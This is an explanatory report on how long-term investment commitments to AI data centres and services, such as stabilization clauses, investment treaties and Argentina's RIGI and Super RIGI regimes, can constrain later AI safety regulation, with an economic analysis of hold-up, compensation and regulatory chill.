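# Long-Term AI Deployment Commitments and Changing Safety Regulation

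## How governments promise companies stable rules

A long-term AI commitment is a contract, permit, investment law or treaty protection under which a company expects to operate an AI system or its infrastructure for many years on agreed terms. Governments make such commitments to attract capital for data centres and computing services, or to buy those services. They also regulate AI for safety, and revise their rules as the technology changes and researchers learn more about its risks. A government that promised stable terms for twenty years may therefore want, in year three, to require a test or shutdown procedure that nobody anticipated when it signed. Whether the promise hinders this depends on its legal form and on which part of the AI deployment it covers.

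Investors in AI data centres commonly plan over ten to twenty years. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a law firm's briefing for investors, says their financial models may assume that the tax regime, power supply, data-transfer rules and operating permissions will stay the same throughout, and that lenders write those assumptions into the loan terms. But states often intervene only after companies have invested heavily, because technology evolves faster than regulation, according to *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026). The paper also notes that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings worldwide have risen more than ninefold since 2016.

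### Four sources of protection

A company can get protection against changing rules from its contract with the government, a statute written for investors, a treaty between states, or the ordinary law of the country where it operates.

| Source | Who has the protection | Against what | For how long | Where the company brings a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilization clause in a contract | The company that signed | Later changes in law, on the subjects the clause covers | Usually the life of the project | The contract's own procedure, often arbitration |
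| Legal stability regime | Every investor that meets the statute's conditions | Changes to the listed rules, such as tax | A set number of years | National courts, or arbitration if the statute offers it |
| Investment treaty | Investors from the other treaty state | Unfair or discriminatory treatment; expropriation without compensation | While the treaty is in force, and often for some years afterwards | An international tribunal |
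| National law | Domestic and foreign companies | Breach of a government contract; unlawful official action; in many countries, uncompensated taking of property | Until the legislature changes the law, within constitutional limits | National courts |

A stabilization clause is a contract term that protects an investor from later changes in law. Shemberg (2008), in *Stabilization Clauses and Human Rights*, a study for the World Bank Group's private-sector arm and a United Nations special representative, sorted these clauses into three types. Under a freezing clause, new laws do not apply to the project. Under an economic equilibrium clause, the company must obey new laws, but the state must restore its financial position, for example through higher tariffs, lower taxes, a longer contract or cash. A hybrid clause also requires the state to restore the company's position, and lists exemption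 from the new law as one way to do so. Some clauses cover only tax and other fiscal terms, while others also cover labour, health and environmental law. A company could therefore use its clause against an AI safety rule only if the clause covers that kind of rule.

A legal stability regime is a statute that gives every qualifying investor fixed rules on listed subjects for a set number of years. Wong and Ali (2023), in *The Legislative Stabilization Clause*, contrast two designs. Armenia's 1994 law let any foreign investor ask for the old version of the foreign investment legislation to apply for five years after it invested. Under Colombia's Law 963 of 2005, an investor that put in at least a minimum amount could sign a contract with the state listing the rules on which its decision to invest had depended. If the state later changed one of those rules for the worse, the old version still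 applied to that investor. Wong and Ali prefer the Colombian design because the government approves each contract and can keep track of what it has promised. Under the Armenian design, an investor can invoke the promise in a dispute even if it did not consider the statute when it invested. Argentina's recent regimes for large investments are also legal stability regimes.

In an investment treaty, states promise each other's investors certain standards of treatment. More than 2,600 such treaties were in force in 2025, according to *Investor-state dispute settlement mechanisms*, a Banque de France bulletin by Iberrakene, Lopez Forero and Renard (2026). Most contain a "sunset clause", which protects existing investments for a period after the treaty ends. Investors challenging regulatory change most often invoke fair and equitable treatment, a standard that appears in almost 95% of treaties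 according to Lightfoot and colleagues. It prohibits arbitrary conduct and, in many readings, breach of legitimate expectations, which are those an investor reasonably formed from a state's assurances and relied on when investing. Treaties also require compensation for indirect expropriation, a measure that leaves ownership in place but destroys most of an investment's value. Two further standards, national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment, bar a state from treating a covered investor worse than comparable domestic investors and investors from third countries, respectively.

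Tribunals disagree about how definite an assurance must be before an investor can rely on it. On a narrow reading, a state owes compensation only for a change that contradicts a specific commitment to the investor. On a broad reading, a change to the general legal framework can be enough. IISD's *State Liability for Regulatory Change*, a critical account from a sustainable-development institute, describes tribunals that have inferred promises from officials' statements and even from irregular contracts. Other tribunals have been stricter with investors. The tribunal in *AES v. Hungary*, quoted by Wong and Ali, remarked that a legal framework is "by definition subject to change". The disagreement matters for AI because ministers trying to attract a data centre may make encouraging statements about light regulation without signing anything.

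Under the police powers doctrine, good-faith, non-discriminatory regulation for public welfare is not expropriation, so states can defend it without owing compensation. *Legal opinion on right to regulate* (Nadakavukaren and Polanco Lazo, 2023) found that the meaning of a related idea, the "right to regulate", is contested both among scholars and in tribunal decisions. Occasionally a treaty favours investors much more. One clause, analysed by the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment (2017), entitles investors, on request, to the treatment that applied when they agreed to invest, which in effect makes it a freezing clause in a treaty between two states.

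Investors enforce these standards through investor-state arbitration (ISDS), in which a foreign investor claims compensation from a state before an international tribunal. The Commonwealth explains that historically only the investor's home state could complain of a treaty breach, and the investor often had no direct recourse beyond the host country's courts or the dispute procedure in its contract. Now the investor can usually file the claim itself. The two sides appoint the arbitrators, the award is binding, and in most cases there is no appeal body. Many awards are made under the convention of the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), and courts in all its member states must enforce them directly.

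National law is the only source of protection available to every company, including a domestic AI developer that has no treaty to rely on. It may include grandfathering, which exempts existing assets or systems from a new rule. National courts do not necessarily treat regulatory change as investment tribunals do. IISD finds that tribunal decisions give private rights more weight than United States law does.

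### Lock-in and regulatory chill

These protections could harm safety in two ways. The first is lock-in, where an existing deployment keeps operating on old terms after better safety rules are known. The second is regulatory chill, where a government delays, weakens or abandons a rule because it fears a legal claim.

Suppose a health ministry signs a fifteen-year contract for an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency, and researchers then discover a type of error that only human review catches. If parliament requires human review everywhere except in the hospitals under the contract, the result is lock-in, where the danger persists only in those hospitals. If the ministry instead drops the requirement for all hospitals because its lawyers expect a legal claim, the result is chill, and patients in hospitals whose AI suppliers were never promised stable rules also face the risk.

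Lock-in is also easier for an outsider to detect, because somebody can compare the exempt system with the current rule, whereas a rule that officials never drafted leaves almost no trace. Not every abandoned measure is a loss to safety. Some proposals are arbitrary or aim to favour a local competitor, and treaties exist partly to deter those. Iberrakene and colleagues concede that it can be hard to tell good-faith regulation from a wilful breach of investor protections.

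### Paying for a rule and being exempt from it

An investor that wins a treaty case normally receives money, and the law it complained about stays in force. Vidigal and Forrest (2024), in *Part Two, Chapters I and II of the ARSIWA*, a commentary on the United Nations articles on state responsibility, contrast this practice with general international law, which requires a state in breach to stop its wrongful conduct and repair the damage. Investment tribunals concentrate on repair, mainly through compensation. In *Mobil v. Canada*, the tribunal found Canada in continuing breach but concluded from this only that the investors could bring further claims for compensation. Some treaties explicitly limit tribunals' powers. CETA, the trade agreement between the European Union and Canada, denies its tribunals any power to determine the legality of the disputed measure.

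One exception is *Chevron v. Ecuador*, in which the tribunal ordered the immediate suspension of a domestic court judgment it found to be tainted by corruption. But that order concerned a single judgment, and Vidigal and Forrest consider such orders limited to highly specific situations.

Under the treaty, a government can therefore adopt a new AI safety rule, lose the case, pay the award, and keep the rule. The award may be large enough to change the government's decision, especially in a poorer country. Awards against emerging and developing economies up to 2023 averaged $285 million, excluding the largest case. A government can also avoid paying by exempting the investor from the rule, but this results in lock-in even though the treaty permits regulation.

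A freezing clause instead purports to exempt the project from the new law. Wong and Ali point out that the state keeps its power to legislate and has promised only to exempt the investment or reimburse it. Shemberg reasons that if a formal claim produces a money award, all types of stabilization clause have a similar effect. Before any award, though, they differ considerably. A company with an economic equilibrium clause must comply and then ask for its costs, whereas a company with a freezing clause can argue that it need not comply at all, and can use that argument to bargain for a lower standard or a later deadline. If the project is an unsafe AI system, people are exposed to the harm during the months or years that the argument lasts.

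### The layers of an AI deployment

An AI deployment consists of several assets, often with different owners, and a promise about one of them does not automatically extend to the rest. McLaughlin (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law*, divides AI systems into algorithms, data and, in many cases, physical hardware. For long commitments a division into four layers is more useful:

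- buildings and power, including land, cooling, water rights and the grid connection;
- chips, the specialised processors that fill the building;
- the model, meaning the trained system together with the software that runs it;
- the service, such as a diagnostic tool or a benefits-screening system, which uses the model to do something for people.

Governments direct their promises mostly at the lower layers, such as data centres, which are typically offered tax relief, permits and access to electricity. Safety rules mostly concern the upper layers, which include the model and the service. McLaughlin distinguishes four kinds of AI regulation. Transparency mandates apply to the model, rules on automated decision-making and limits on market access generally apply to the service, and restrictions on collecting, storing and transferring data apply across the layers. A twenty-year promise about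 property tax on a data centre therefore gives its owner no ground to resist a safety test for the models that run there.

Treaty protection also varies across the layers. Lightfoot and colleagues, two of whom practise at a law firm, expect data centres abroad to qualify as investments under most treaties. They think software, source code and data could also qualify, but no published award has decided whether data does. A company that serves a country only over the internet and has no office or equipment there may be classed as a trader, which would leave it outside the treaty. In large financings, separate entities may own the land, equipment and intellectual property and run the operations, so Quinn Emanuel advises investors to check treaty coverage for each.

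Still, the layers depend on one another commercially. A strict limit on training large models could leave a building designed for that purpose unused, and the owner might then argue that the state had destroyed the investment. The owner would rely on a treaty standard such as indirect expropriation, since the state would not have broken its tax promise.

### Why investors ask for stable rules

Governments promise companies stable rules mainly because of hold-up, which occurs when a government worsens the terms after an investor has committed capital it cannot withdraw. Before construction, a company can take its data centre to another country, and governments compete to offer good conditions. Afterwards, the campus is tied to one grid connection, one water system and one set of permits. Quinn Emanuel observes that the host state then has more practical leverage than it had when it was trying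 to attract the project. It could raise taxes or electricity charges, and the company would probably keep operating as long as revenue covered its running costs. A company that foresees this will demand a higher return from the start or stay away, so a credible promise can benefit both sides. Lenders have the same worry, and Shemberg found that they often treat stabilization as essential to financing a project in an emerging market.

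A new safety rule differs from hold-up because its purpose is to protect people rather than to extract money from a captive investor, though the two may look alike in the company's accounts. A clause that covers every change in law covers both. Shemberg found clauses that protect investors not only from arbitrary changes but also from non-discriminatory, good-faith and even foreseeable ones.

The promises' effect on investment is also uncertain. Wong and Ali reviewed national case studies and judged the evidence on legislative promises generally inconclusive. Brazil has refused to sign treaties with investor-state arbitration, yet its net foreign direct investment was 3% of GDP in 2023, which Iberrakene and colleagues describe as median among South American emerging economies.

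### Kinds of evidence

Most of the evidence comes from mining, energy, tobacco and infrastructure, where companies invest large sums in one place and depend on official permission. Data centres are closely comparable, but AI models are less so because companies can update or withdraw them far more quickly than a mine or a toll road.

Surveys of contract texts show what companies could demand. Shemberg studied 76 contracts and 12 model contracts, mostly supplied by law firms because no public collection existed. This sample shows how lawyers draft contracts, but it cannot establish how common each clause is worldwide or whether companies use it. Arbitration decisions show how tribunals treat the claims that reach them, but provide little evidence about threats that succeeded before anyone filed a claim.

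Researchers study regulatory chill with different methods depending on when it occurs. When officials hold back from regulating before any company has threatened them, there is no dated event to test statistically, so researchers use interviews and case histories. Once an investor has filed a claim or a tribunal has ruled, researchers can compare regulation before and after, in the same country or in others considering a similar rule. Berge and Berger (2019), in *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?*, observed that most of the evidence came from anecdotes and case studies, and that little was known about whether chill is systemic.

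Concessions are long contracts under which private firms build or run public services, and data on their renegotiation indicate how often supposedly fixed terms change. National courts have ruled on which powers a government can promise not to use under its own law. Technology disputes are the closest to this report's subject, but they are few, and Lightfoot and colleagues found that most of those filed so far do not concern new regulation.

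## How long AI commitments last and how fast AI rules change

Argentina offers large investors thirty years of stable rules on tax, customs and foreign exchange, and in 2025 OpenAI joined a plan to build a data centre there on those terms. Argentina's Congress is considering a more generous regime, partly intended for such projects. The legal texts of both regimes are public, so anyone can check exactly what they guarantee and whether any of it could interfere with an AI safety rule.

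### RIGI and Stargate Argentina

Congress created the existing regime, known by its Spanish initials RIGI ("incentive regime for large investments"), in Title VII of Law 27,742 in July 2024. An investor puts at least $200 million into a project in one of the listed sectors, which include technology, energy and mining, and sets up a company or branch solely for that project. This single-project vehicle receives tax, customs and foreign-exchange benefits that the state promises to keep stable for thirty years, and can take disputes with the state to international arbitration.

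In October 2025 OpenAI and Sur Energy, an Argentine energy company, announced a letter of intent for Stargate Argentina, a data centre of up to 500 megawatts under RIGI that could cost up to $25 billion. Sur Energy would develop the site with partners, and OpenAI would buy computing capacity from it. A letter of intent normally does not oblige anyone to build. Neither company appears to have announced an approved RIGI application or a start of construction since. The thirty years would begin only once the government admitted the project.

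The government has kept adjusting RIGI. *Decreto 1366/2026* (Boletín Oficial, 2026), dated 13 November 2026, changed the definition of a local supplier so that a firm incorporated and domiciled in Argentina now qualifies whoever owns its shares. It also confirmed that buying shares in a vehicle after it has applied does not in itself alter the vehicle's rights. A company that the government never assessed may therefore control an AI data centre in year twenty, with the original promise still in force.

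### The Super RIGI bill in Congress

President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a second regime, known as Super RIGI, in May 2026. It would cover projects of at least $1 billion in "new economic activities", meaning activities that do not yet exist in Argentina or are only at an experimental or pilot stage. The definition includes services linked to strategic technological and digital infrastructure. It does not name AI, but a very large AI data centre could plausibly qualify.

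The lower house passed the bill on 24 June by 130 votes to 106, with 7 abstentions (La Nación, 2026). It then stalled in the Senate, where four senators allied with the government declined to sign the committee report needed for a floor vote because they wanted investors to give priority to Argentine suppliers, according to Perfil's *Aliados del Gobierno trabaron el dictamen del Súper RIGI* (2026). The government accepted a minimum share for local suppliers and a requirement that large data-centre projects have their own electrical substations. But M24Digital's *Super-RIGI* (2026) reported on 3 September that the committees were still short of signatures and had adjourned until the following week, although the government was aiming for a floor vote on 10 September. A day later, Pokorowski's *Duro revés para Milei en el Senado* (2026) reported that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing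 party's senators, had asked the allies for patience.

The Senate does not appear to have voted on Super RIGI since then. In late October it approved, by 60 votes to 2, a separate regime called RIIR for investments from $12 million. La Prensa's *Media sanción de la Cámara Alta al nuevo régimen de incentivos fiscales* describes RIIR's main aim as developing industries that supply large mining projects, and it too offers thirty years of fiscal stability. Ybarra (2026) pointed out in *Patricia Bullrich encuentra obstáculos en el Senado* that if the Senate passes Super RIGI with amendments, the bill must return to the lower house.

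The bill may also affect Stargate Argentina before it becomes law. It excludes any vehicle that has applied to the older RIGI, and any project substantially similar to one in such an application, even if the applicant later withdrew. A developer that expects the better terms to pass therefore has a reason to wait.

### What the bill would fix for thirty years

The committee version of the bill, printed in the Cámara de Diputados' *Orden del Día Nº 149* (2026) five days before the lower house voted, stabilizes four subjects. They are tax, customs, social security and foreign exchange. The benefits include:

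- income tax at 15%;
- a tax on dividends of 7%, falling to 3.5% after four years;
- employer social security contributions of 10% for new employees;
- no export duties on the project's goods.

Under Article 75, a project would keep its benefits for thirty years after admission, even if the regime were repealed or the rules on those four subjects became harsher. New taxes and tax increases would not apply to the project, but it would still benefit from any tax cut. Before collecting a tax that a change in the law had created or raised, the tax agency would have to prove that the project's burden had not increased. There are a few exceptions, including increases in the value-added tax rate and rules against tax avoidance.

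The commitments could last well beyond thirty years from the bill's passage. Companies could apply for five years after the implementing regulations took effect, and the president could extend that period once, by up to a year. If the regulations took effect at the start of 2027, a project admitted at the end of 2032 would keep its terms until the end of 2062. If Congress repealed the regime in 2030, no new projects could join, but those already admitted would keep their terms.

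These terms suit a data centre's building better than its equipment. The import duty exemption covers goods in the approved investment plan until the project starts up, and excludes goods for operation and maintenance. The first chips could enter duty-free, but replacements bought a few years later apparently would not. The bill also prohibits expanding an approved project, so an operator that wanted a second campus would need to submit a new application.

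### Wording that could reach AI safety rules

AI safety, data protection and environmental law are not among the four stabilized subjects. If Argentina later required developers to test their models or report accidents, Article 75 would not exempt a Super RIGI company. But some of the bill's other guarantees are broader, and a company could try to use them against particular safety measures.

The most important guarantee is in Article 74, where the state promises that the project can operate without interruption unless a court orders otherwise and the company has first had a chance to defend itself. The state also calls continued operation throughout the project's useful life "essential". Suppose that an Argentine safety authority discovers that criminals are using a model in the data centre to break into hospital networks, and that a new law allows the authority to shut down the facility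 immediately. The operator could reply that only a court may do so, and only after a hearing, which could matter in an emergency even if it delayed the shutdown by only a few days.

The authority might avoid the problem by ordering the developer to withdraw the model while the building kept operating. Whether that would work depends on what the approved investment plan counts as the project. If the project is a data centre that rents out computing capacity, an order against one customer's model does not obviously interrupt it. If the same company runs the model and the plan describes an AI service, the guarantee would be easier to invoke. The clause also has an ordinary justification, since it stops officials from closing a lawful business without a hearing. It restricts how the state can halt a project but leaves it free to set safety standards.

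Article 74 also guarantees that the project's products can be exported without any type of restriction. For an AI data centre, the product could be computing time, a model's answers or perhaps the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. If Argentina later wanted to stop exports of a dangerous model, the company could claim that the guarantee covered those exports. Article 55, which deals with imports and exports in more detail, prohibits only restrictions "of an economic nature", which seems to leave room for security controls. A court might read Article 74 the same way, but its wording contains no such limit.

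Article 56 also protects the project from regulatory restrictions on the supply, transport or processing of inputs for its exports, including rules that give priority to domestic supply. Electricity is one such input, although the drafters seem to have had gas and minerals in mind. If the grid ran short in a heatwave and the government gave households priority, the operator of a data centre that sold computing services abroad could object. A company might also argue that personal data is an input and that privacy law restricts its processing. That argument is weaker, because the article's examples concern competition between buyers for the same supplies.

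If a later rule conflicted with one of these guarantees, the result would depend on who made the rule. Article 2 voids any rule or action by a participating province or municipality that limits or obstructs the rights in the law, although it also preserves the legitimate exercise of local powers. If a participating province ordered data centres to pause during a safety investigation, the order could therefore be void. Article 2 does not name Congress. But under Article 25 the company acquires its rights and incentives as something comparable to property, and no later rule may alter them, so the bill would work like a freezing clause for this limited set of rights. A national shutdown law would remain in force for everyone else, but the company could claim an exemption from the part that conflicted with its guarantee.

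The bill protects environmental law more explicitly. An applicant must submit a technical study showing that the project will not compromise natural resources or the local population's supply of energy and water. The bill states that this study does not replace the environmental permits and impact assessments that national, provincial or municipal law requires. It has no comparable provision for AI safety.

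The rules on admission have the same gap. The authority can reject an application only on listed grounds. These include insufficient investment, technical infeasibility, distortion of the local market and serious harm to the surrounding area, but not the danger of the AI system that the project would run. Missing permits are also a ground for rejection, so if Argentina required companies to get a licence for high-risk AI systems before applying, the authority could reject a project without one.

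### The case for the regime and its critics

The government's argument is essentially the hold-up problem. One stated aim of the bill is to create the predictability and stability that certain industries need to develop in Argentina. Perfil's *Súper RIGI* (2026) reported that Milei promised greater advantages than the original RIGI for sectors that had never existed in the country. Argentina's economic history gives investors particular reason to want such assurances. Eduardo Vischi, the senator who promoted the smaller RIIR scheme, told the chamber that the country's macroeconomic upheavals had made investing very difficult and that companies needed "clear and stable" rules.

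Opponents in the lower house said Super RIGI was tailor-made for large corporations and would be costly for public finances, workers and the provinces, according to *Para llegar al recinto, el oficialismo introdujo cambios* (Muñoz, 2026). To get the bill out of committee, the government had accepted clauses on transparency, local development and sustainability, and changes to the criteria for a "new activity". In the Senate debate on RIIR, the Peronist Jorge Capitanich complained that investment regimes were multiplying like "patches". He wanted similar advantages for companies already operating in Argentina, many of which he said were being driven into bankruptcy.

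Neither side's reported arguments deal with AI safety, which is understandable in a debate about tax incentives. The senators discussed large data centres, but Perfil's *Súper RIGI* (2026) describes the issue there as power generation. As a result, a guarantee of uninterrupted operation for an AI project could become law without anyone having asked how it would apply to an unsafe model.

### Other long commitments

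Other governments have made long promises to AI investors, mostly about tax. In its February 2026 budget, India announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that use Indian data centres to provide cloud services to customers around the world. The holiday covers tax on the companies' income and includes no promise about the rules for AI systems that run in those data centres.

In the United States, many incentives come from the states. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, exempts their equipment from sales tax until 2035 for companies that sign an agreement with the state's economic development agency. A 2023 law allows the largest investors to keep the exemption until 2040, or until 2050 if they commit more capital and jobs. The exemption also covers replacement servers, so it is worth more to an AI company than one limited to construction.

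Contracts for AI services tend to be shorter. In August 2025 the US Army signed an agreement with Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software, worth up to $10 billion over as many as ten years. As the customer, the government can decide what it orders, but it may also come to depend on Palantir, and a new safety requirement could affect the product it is buying.

Private contracts for power and computing can also commit companies for long periods. Microsoft agreed in September 2024 to buy electricity for twenty years from a reactor that Constellation Energy plans to restart at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing capacity from Amazon Web Services over seven years. Governments made no promises in these contracts, so the contracts cannot directly restrict new legislation. But they give companies large fixed costs, and so a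 stronger reason to oppose any rule that would leave the electricity or chips unused.

None of these commitments, as published, freezes AI safety law. The unpassed Super RIGI bill comes closest, since it would guarantee continued operation and unrestricted exports. The absence of a freeze is more certain for statutes than for contracts, because companies and agencies rarely publish their contracts in full. A confidential agreement could contain a change-in-law clause, which divides the cost of complying with new laws between the parties.

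### How quickly the rules have changed

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. Most rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, were due in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these two deadlines to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. A supplier that signed a ten-year contract for a hiring system in late 2024 would have learned about a year later that its compliance date might move back by up to sixteen months.

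American federal policy has changed more abruptly. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, in January 2025. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut access to models. A government can therefore act on models directly, without changing the tax terms or power supply of the data centers where they run.

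Rules for data centres have also changed, mainly because of electricity. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and lifted the moratorium in January 2022, when it began to select projects by stricter standards, including energy efficiency. In Ireland, the grid operator effectively stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin from about 2021. In December 2025, the energy regulator replaced that policy with one that admits new data centres if they provide enough generation or storage to match their demand. Illinois had offered data centres tax incentives since 2019, but in 2026 it moved to suspend the incentives for new projects.

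| Commitment or rule | Date | Duration or change | Main layer affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commitments** | | | |
| Argentina, RIGI | July 2024 | 30 years from admission | Buildings and power |
| Argentina, Super RIGI bill | Lower house vote, June 2026 | 30 years from admission, if enacted | Buildings and power |
| India, cloud tax holiday | February 2026 | Until 2047 | Buildings and chips |
| Virginia, sales tax exemption | Extended in 2023 | Until 2035; 2040 or 2050 for the largest investors | Chips and other equipment |
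| Microsoft and Constellation, electricity | September 2024 | 20 years | Power |
| US Army and Palantir, software | August 2025 | Up to 10 years | Service |
| OpenAI and Amazon, computing | November 2025 | 7 years | Chips |
| **Rule changes** | | | |
| Singapore, data-centre moratorium | 2019 to January 2022 | Lifted after about 3 years | Buildings and power |
| Ireland, limits on grid connections | About 2021 to December 2025 | Replaced after about 4 years | Power |
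| US, executive order on AI safety | October 2023 | Revoked after less than 15 months | Model |
| EU, AI Act rules for high-risk systems | August 2024 | Delay of up to 16 months proposed after 15 months | Service |
| Illinois, data-centre incentives | 2026 | Suspension for new projects | Buildings and chips |
| US, order affecting Anthropic | June 2026 | Anthropic cut access to models | Model |

Several of these changes relaxed or delayed a rule, so a company with a long commitment would sometimes prefer the new rule to the old one. Super RIGI would let a project accept any tax reduction and refuse any tax increase. If a country gave AI companies the same choice over safety rules, each company could keep whichever version was least demanding.

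Unlike the American order, the data-centre measures in Singapore, Ireland and Illinois restricted newcomers and mostly let existing data centres continue on their old terms. Governments often prefer this approach because it avoids a dispute with companies that have already spent their money. It works reasonably well for an electricity shortage, since refusing new connections stops the shortage from getting worse, but badly for a newly discovered fault in an AI model, where the danger comes from systems already in use.

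For that reason, a ten-year contract for an AI service may restrict safety policy more than a thirty-year tax promise to a data centre. If a hospital or army has organised its work around one supplier's system, it has to apply the new requirement to that system, and may have to renegotiate the price, replace the software or stop using it for a time.

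## Economic theory: when a promise of stable rules helps and when it does harm

Economists have modelled how a promise of stable rules makes worthwhile investment possible, and also how it encourages companies to build things that a government will later have good reason to close. Which effect is larger depends mostly on why the rules are likely to change. A hypothetical AI deployment illustrates both effects. It costs $100 million to build and earns $150 million unless the government closes it before it has earned anything.

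### The hold-up problem

The economist Raymond Vernon described hold-up by host governments in 1971. His theory, which became known as the obsolescing bargain, holds that a foreign company's original terms lose their force once it has built something it cannot move. The example shows how the fear of this can prevent a worthwhile investment.

Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that researchers will discover a fault that justifies closing the deployment. The deployment's expected value is 0.9 × 150 − 100 = +35, so it is worth building. Suppose there is also a 0.3 chance that the government will take the earnings, for instance through a special charge on a company that can no longer leave. The probability that the company keeps its earnings falls to 0.6, and the expected value falls to 0.6 × 150 − 100 = −10. The company therefore doesn't build, and the government has nothing to tax. A promise that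 rules out only opportunistic changes restores the expected value to +35, while the company still bears the risk of a safety closure.

A government that promises stable rules to attract investment has some reason to break the promise once the company has invested, so the promise is worth little unless somebody else can enforce it. Horn and Tangerås (2021), in *Economics of International Investment Agreements*, argue that investment treaties between rich and developing countries exist mainly to provide this enforcement. Treaties between rich countries are harder to justify on these grounds, because their constitutions and courts already make promises credible. In their model, a treaty between rich countries raises investor protection beyond what each country would choose for its own benefit, and investors gain at the expense of the rest of society.

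Economists disagree about how strongly investment treaties affect investment in practice. In *Regulatory Chill and the Effect of Investor State Dispute Settlements*, Janeba (2016) reviews work by Busse, Berger, Neumayer and others, who found that stricter arbitration provisions had little or no effect on total investment flows. But Egger and Merlo, who used data on individual German multinationals, found that treaties increased investment.

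### How compensation leads to over-investment

Now suppose the government is honest but the technology is riskier, with a 0.4 chance of a justified safety closure. A closure is justified if it prevents more harm than the 150 in earnings it destroys. The expected value is again −10, so nobody will build the deployment without a promise, and this time that is the right outcome.

If the state promises to pay 150 for any closure, the company builds because it receives 150 whatever happens and makes a profit of 50. The state expects to pay 0.4 × 150 = 60, so the company and the state together still expect to lose 10. Partial compensation can have the same effect, since any payment above 25 makes the project profitable on average (0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 25 = 100).

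*The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) analyses this problem for landowners whose property the state takes for public projects. If the state's decision does not depend on how owners use their land, paying them nothing is efficient and paying them in full is not, because an owner who expects full payment has no reason to consider that a new building may soon be demolished. But if owners can influence the decision through what they build, neither rule is generally efficient. An AI supplier might similarly make its system less likely to be shut down by making a hospital dependent on it.

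*An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986) extended the argument to legal change in general. Kaplow reasoned that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like other uncertainty, which society normally leaves to markets. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003), a later restatement, compared compensation for legal change with flood relief. People build too much on flood plains if the government pays for flood damage, and companies likewise invest too much in products that may turn out to be hazardous if the government compensates them when it bans such products.

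Compensation also weakens a company's reasons to make its product safer. Suppose that spending 10 on testing and redesign would reduce the chance of closure from 0.4 to 0.2. Without compensation, the company would spend the money, since its expected profit would rise from −10 to 0.8 × 150 − 110 = +10. With full compensation, the same spending would reduce its profit from 50 to 40.

Kaplow goes further, arguing that when a regulator discovers a hazard that was present all along, efficiency can require the government to apply the new rule retroactively, for example by making the company liable for past harm. Otherwise companies would consider only the harm that occurs after the discovery. He excludes harms that arise from changed circumstances. By this reasoning, a developer whose diagnostic model had always missed a disease in some patients should expect liability for earlier errors, but a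 developer whose model became dangerous only when criminals invented a new kind of attack should not.

*Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* (Miceli, 2007) challenges the case against compensation with a model in which landowners invest efficiently whatever the compensation rule. This result may not apply to foreign AI developers, because the landowners in the model also authorise how much land the government acquires, whereas a foreign developer does not normally vote on the host country's safety rules.

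Kaplow expects companies to insure themselves against the risk of legal change or to spread it among many shareholders. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, replies that such insurance is largely unavailable, because one new law causes losses at many companies at once. He concludes that new standards should generally be somewhat milder than the conventional calculation implies. Shavell's argument is stronger for a start-up with one product than for a large company with thousands of shareholders.

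### Separating safety from opportunism

The two halves of the example suggest that a government should protect companies from opportunistic changes but let them bear the risk of justified safety rules. To do this, it has to distinguish the two kinds of change. Kaplow offers a useful test, which is whether it would be good if companies anticipated the measure. Companies that expect the state to seize dangerous assets will acquire fewer of them, which is desirable, but if they expect it to seize any profitable asset, they will invest less in everything.

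The table below shows only the financial effects of three kinds of promise on the two deployments. The expected values assume that the company builds.

| Chance of safety closure | Chance of opportunistic taking | What the state compensates | Company's expected value | State's expected receipts | Does the company build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | Nothing | −10 | +45 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | Opportunistic changes | +35 | 0 | Yes |
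| 0.1 | 0.3 | Every change | +50 | −15 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0 | Nothing | −10 | 0 | No |
| 0.4 | 0 | Opportunistic changes | −10 | 0 | No |
| 0.4 | 0 | Every change | +50 | −60 | Yes |

Only the promise limited to opportunistic changes leads to the right decision on both deployments. Compensation for every change secures the good deployment but also finances the bad one.

A broad promise also has political drawbacks. Kaplow notes that a government can prolong a policy after voters have rejected it if repealing it is expensive. Companies also have more reason to lobby for a privilege if they know they will receive compensation when it ends.

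### When compensation improves regulation and when it chills it

The duty to pay also affects whether the government closes the deployment, sometimes for the better. The example so far has left this out by assuming that the government closes the deployment whenever closure is justified. In Horn and Tangerås's model, the government learns how harmful an industry is only after firms have invested. The host country's surplus from letting them operate is *V*, and their operating profit is *Π*. A government that pays nothing closes the industry whenever *V* is below zero, but the two countries together gain from closure only when *V* + *Π* is below zero.

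In the example, *Π* is 150. If the deployment causes net harm of 40 to residents, a government that owes no compensation will close it, destroying 150 in earnings to prevent 40 in harm. If the government must pay 150, it will close the deployment only when the harm exceeds 150, which is also when closure benefits the two countries together. Compensation equal to the true loss can therefore make a state give proper weight to the lost earnings.

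An award larger than the loss causes regulatory chill. A government that expected to pay 250 would tolerate harm of 200, even though closure would prevent more harm than the loss it caused. Legal costs have a similar effect. If defending the claim cost 20 on top of a payment of 150, the government would tolerate harm of 160. Chill also occurs when some of the benefits of regulation go to other countries. If the deployment caused harm of 200 but half of it fell on other countries, the government would weigh a benefit of 100 at home against a payment of 150 and let the deployment continue.

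Supporters of compensation often assume "fiscal illusion", meaning that officials ignore costs that do not appear in their budget. Kaplow points out that the benefits of regulation do not normally appear there either. A ministry receives no revenue for preventing an AI accident, but compensation comes out of public funds. If officials count only what enters their budget, making them pay the full cost of a safety rule will lead them to regulate too little.

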